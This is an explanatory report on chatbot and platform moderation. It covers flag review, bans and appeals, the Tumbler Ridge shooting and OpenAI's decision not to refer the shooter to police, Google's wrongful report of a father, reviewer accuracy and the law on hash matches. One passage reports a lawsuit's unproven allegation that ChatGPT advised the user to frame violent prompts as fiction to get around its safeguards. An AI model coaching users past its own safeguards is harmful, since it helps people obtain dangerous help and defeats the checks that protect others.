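2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review.
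3. Investigators assess a small number of serious cases against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.
5. A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision.

In *Transparency & content moderation*, a more general page, OpenAI commits to less. Its staff "may review" flagged content, and the company "may notify" users of its reasons. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it seems unlikely that a person looks at every flag.

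Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, and bans accounts for repeated violations, for breaches of its terms or for signing up from an unsupported country. Banned users can log in and appeal through a form, and the company's Safeguards team investigates. According to Anthropic, they can also export their data, though the type of violation may limit what they get.

Child abuse images are handled separately. US federal law requires providers to report them to NCMEC but not to search for them. ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*, the manual for an open-source moderation tool, describes how the software sends suspected material to a queue that only three staff roles can open, then guides the reviewer through the report. US federal law imposes no comparable duty to report threats of violence, whereas Article 10 in China requires reports of any illegal or unhealthy information.

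### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 a year earlier. Appeals rose from 35,000 to 398,000, and reversals from about 1,000 to 42,000. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each half of 2025, compared with nearly 11% in the first half of 2026.

These figures cover every reason for a ban, including location, so the increase may have little to do with what people typed. They also don't give the rate of wrongful bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the rest had been wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. The true number is probably much lower, since spammers rarely appeal and people with a good case have more reason to. Still, the success rate of appeals tripled while bans multiplied, which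 suggests that some of the new detection was less accurate or that reviewers became more lenient.

Anthropic sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 84% of them, and a classifier for images not on the hash lists produced 13%. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a figure of 126,597 reports for the same period, but no count of police referrals or successful appeals. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several reports can concern the same user or file. The number of reports is therefore not the number of offenders.

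A company that hears appeals against its own bans is not an independent judge. In the EU, users of some services can take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles social media cases. According to its *Transparency Report* (2025), it had made over 1,500 decisions by August 2025 and overturned the platform in more than three quarters of them. People with strong cases are more likely to seek outside review, so the platforms' overall error rate must be far lower. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says its European users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions internally, and lists outside dispute settlement among the subjects it reports on.

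### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reported them.

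On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

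The threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI's reviewers found no credible or imminent planning. They may have been right on a literal reading of the rule, because an attack eight months away is hardly imminent. If so, the rule was more at fault than the way they applied it.

The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Israel National News, reported that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days and that some employees urged OpenAI at the time to notify the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the investigations team recommended a referral and that the department responsible for public relations rejected it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department was involved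 in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. According to the letter, OpenAI worked on these criteria with outside experts "several months" before February 2026. If the looser criteria were already in force before the shooting, OpenAI might have found the case in time by rechecking recent bans against them. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators and periodic checks on its automated thresholds for violence.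 Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, quoted by DW, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that the province sued later that month, after OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the conversations but withheld those about making weapons and explosives, and that an RCMP investigation is continuing.

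OpenAI asked the court in early December to dismiss the cases. It argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court, and its application to chatbots is largely unresolved, according to commentary from LawAI. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals also count against OpenAI, because so many from one person were a strong signal that reviewers apparently never acted on beyond the first ban.

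The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to avoid the safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) gives the date of the dismissal hearing as 11 February 2027.

### The father whom Google reported

An older case involved the opposite error. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a San Francisco father she called Mark. His toddler had a painful swelling in the groin in February 2021, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cured the infection. Meanwhile, Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account.

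Google's classifier for unlisted images flagged the pictures, a human reviewer confirmed the flag, and the company reported Mark to NCMEC and disabled his account. He lost his email, photographs and phone number, which was also with Google. The San Francisco police obtained his data with a warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had trouble telling him so because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google rejected Mark's appeal and kept the account closed even after the police had cleared him.

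Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. It also said that a later search of the account had found a second item it considered problematic, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The company had consulted paediatricians to help reviewers recognise medical pictures. But the decisive facts were the nurse's request and the doctor's prescription, which training in dermatology would not reveal.

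The Tumbler Ridge reviewers also lacked context. They had the conversations but presumably did not know that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms during one of the visits. The police did not know about the conversations. A second reviewer at either company, shown the same material, would have lacked the same context.

Google has since changed its appeals process, Hill reported in November 2023. The company now tells users when they are accused of child exploitation, instead of citing only a "severe violation" of its policies, and gives them more opportunity to explain. This helps because a parent can supply the facts a reviewer lacks. But users can explain only after Google has reported them to NCMEC, which is too late to prevent an investigation, though an appeal can still restore the account.

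### How reliable reviewers are

People often disagree about the same content. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) examined a classifier for toxic comments that scored 0.95 when the majority opinion of human raters was taken as the truth. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork. It fell to 0.73 when the researchers compared the classifier with individual raters. The verdict on a borderline exchange therefore depends partly on which reviewer receives it.

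Reviewers may also defer to the software's judgement. The best experiments on this come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even for the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A moderator is in a similar position when a picture arrives labelled "suspected child abuse". To avoid this influence, the operator would have to hide the labels and also mix in unflagged items without telling reviewers which they are, because reviewers would otherwise know that software had flagged everything in the queue.

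Very low precision can cause the opposite error. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If moderators reacted in the same way to a queue full of false alarms, like the matches from Amazon's training-data scan, a check with 95% recall would have an effective recall of

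0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 67%.

Human review also requires many staff. The hypothetical service from the first section, with about 5,950 flags a day, would need 12 or 13 people working eight-hour shifts if each flag took a minute. Reading a long conversation properly might take ten minutes. At that rate the service would need about 124 people, and an employer under pressure to save money may allow reviewers only a minute per flag.

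Review work harms many of the people who do it. In a survey of content moderators by Spence and colleagues (2024), more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those exposed to disturbing material more often tended to be worse off. People who label examples for a library face the same material. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya, paid between $1.32 and $2 an hour by a contractor, had read graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter.

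Employers can reduce the exposure, but this sometimes makes reviews less accurate. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested two measures on working reviewers at Google. Showing pictures in grey reduced their emotional effect, while blurring them completely made the job difficult. Grey pictures would also hide the redness of an infection, which Google's reviewers had looked for in Mark's photographs.

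### Matches that nobody has viewed

A provider could spare its staff from viewing the images by reporting hash matches without opening the files, but in the United States this can weaken a prosecution. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company opens a customer's file on its own initiative, the police don't need a warrant to look at what the company saw, but they do need one to go further. It is unclear whether this exception covers a picture that the company's software matched by hash but no employee opened.

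The federal appeal courts disagree:

| Case | Ruling on opening an unviewed match without a warrant |
|---|---|
| *Reddick*, Fifth Circuit (2018) | Lawful, because the match had already revealed what the file was |
| *Miller*, Sixth Circuit (2020) | Lawful, because the match made the contents virtually certain |
| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit (2021) | Unlawful, because the agent learned more than Google had |
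| *Maher*, Second Circuit (2024) | Unlawful, but the evidence stood because the police had acted in good faith |

In *Wilson*, Google reported four email attachments whose hashes matched pictures that its staff had previously classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments, but a government agent opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for a wider search. The Ninth Circuit held that the agent had gone beyond Google's search, because Google's report gave only a general category and the agent saw exactly what the pictures showed. It overturned the federal conviction. A California state court had already accepted the same search and upheld Wilson's separate state convictions.

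The argument from virtual certainty is much stronger for an exact hash than for a perceptual one. Miller had not challenged the reliability of Google's hashing, so the Sixth Circuit could assume it. A defendant whose file matched at a wide threshold like Amazon's would have good reason to challenge the match's reliability. A classifier's result on a new picture is even less certain, because there is no original that a person has already confirmed to be illegal.

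In *Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC acts as a government body or agent when it examines reported email. The reporting form therefore has a field for whether the company viewed the file. If nobody did, NCMEC generally leaves it closed and the police apply for a warrant before looking. That delays the case, and may delay help for a child who is being abused. A human check before reporting avoids the delay and catches some false positives, but it means another employee has to see the picture.

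### Wider referral and its costs

The main argument for telling the police more often is that providers may learn of threats before anyone else. Threat-assessment professionals told Mother Jones (2026) that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing, although few had led to attacks. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, favours a legal duty to report serious threats after experts have screened the content. It concedes that a case like Tumbler Ridge, without a clear imminent threat, might still be difficult. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them. A legal duty would at least mean that the decision to report was not entirely the company's.

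The main difficulty is the rarity of attackers. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack, and that its software and reviewers together refer 90% of the attackers and only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive 45 correct referrals and about 5,000 wrong ones, a precision of

45 / (45 + 5,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Each wrong referral gives the police somebody's private conversations and may bring officers to that person's door. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, notes that OpenAI itself told the *Globe and Mail* that unannounced visits could distress a young person. The law journal article adds that a startled person may react in a way that escalates into serious harm.

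Even a correct referral may not prevent an attack. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab points out that Van Rootselaar was already well known to the police, and argues that providers lack the context to tell when a threat is real. A report could still have given officers new information and might have affected a decision about the firearms, though nobody can know whether it would have.

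People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them. Many users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed its referral policy in August 2025, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. Some evidence from therapy suggests that the deterrent effect can be serious. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they imposed *Tarasoff*-style duties on therapists, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have kept quiet about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients likely to have them. The comparison can't fully account for other differences between states, and a chatbot is not a therapist, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting means less violence.

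NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes a compromise. Providers would have to publish and follow a policy on violent threats that does not involve general monitoring of conversations, and a person would review every referral to the police. Avoiding general monitoring also has a legal advantage in the United States, where a company that searches under government orders may count as an agent of the state and might then need a warrant for its scans. Referrals would cover threats that are credible, specific and imminent. This threshold is stricter than the one OpenAI used in 2025, so the framework would probably have left the decision about Van Rootselaar's first account to the company.
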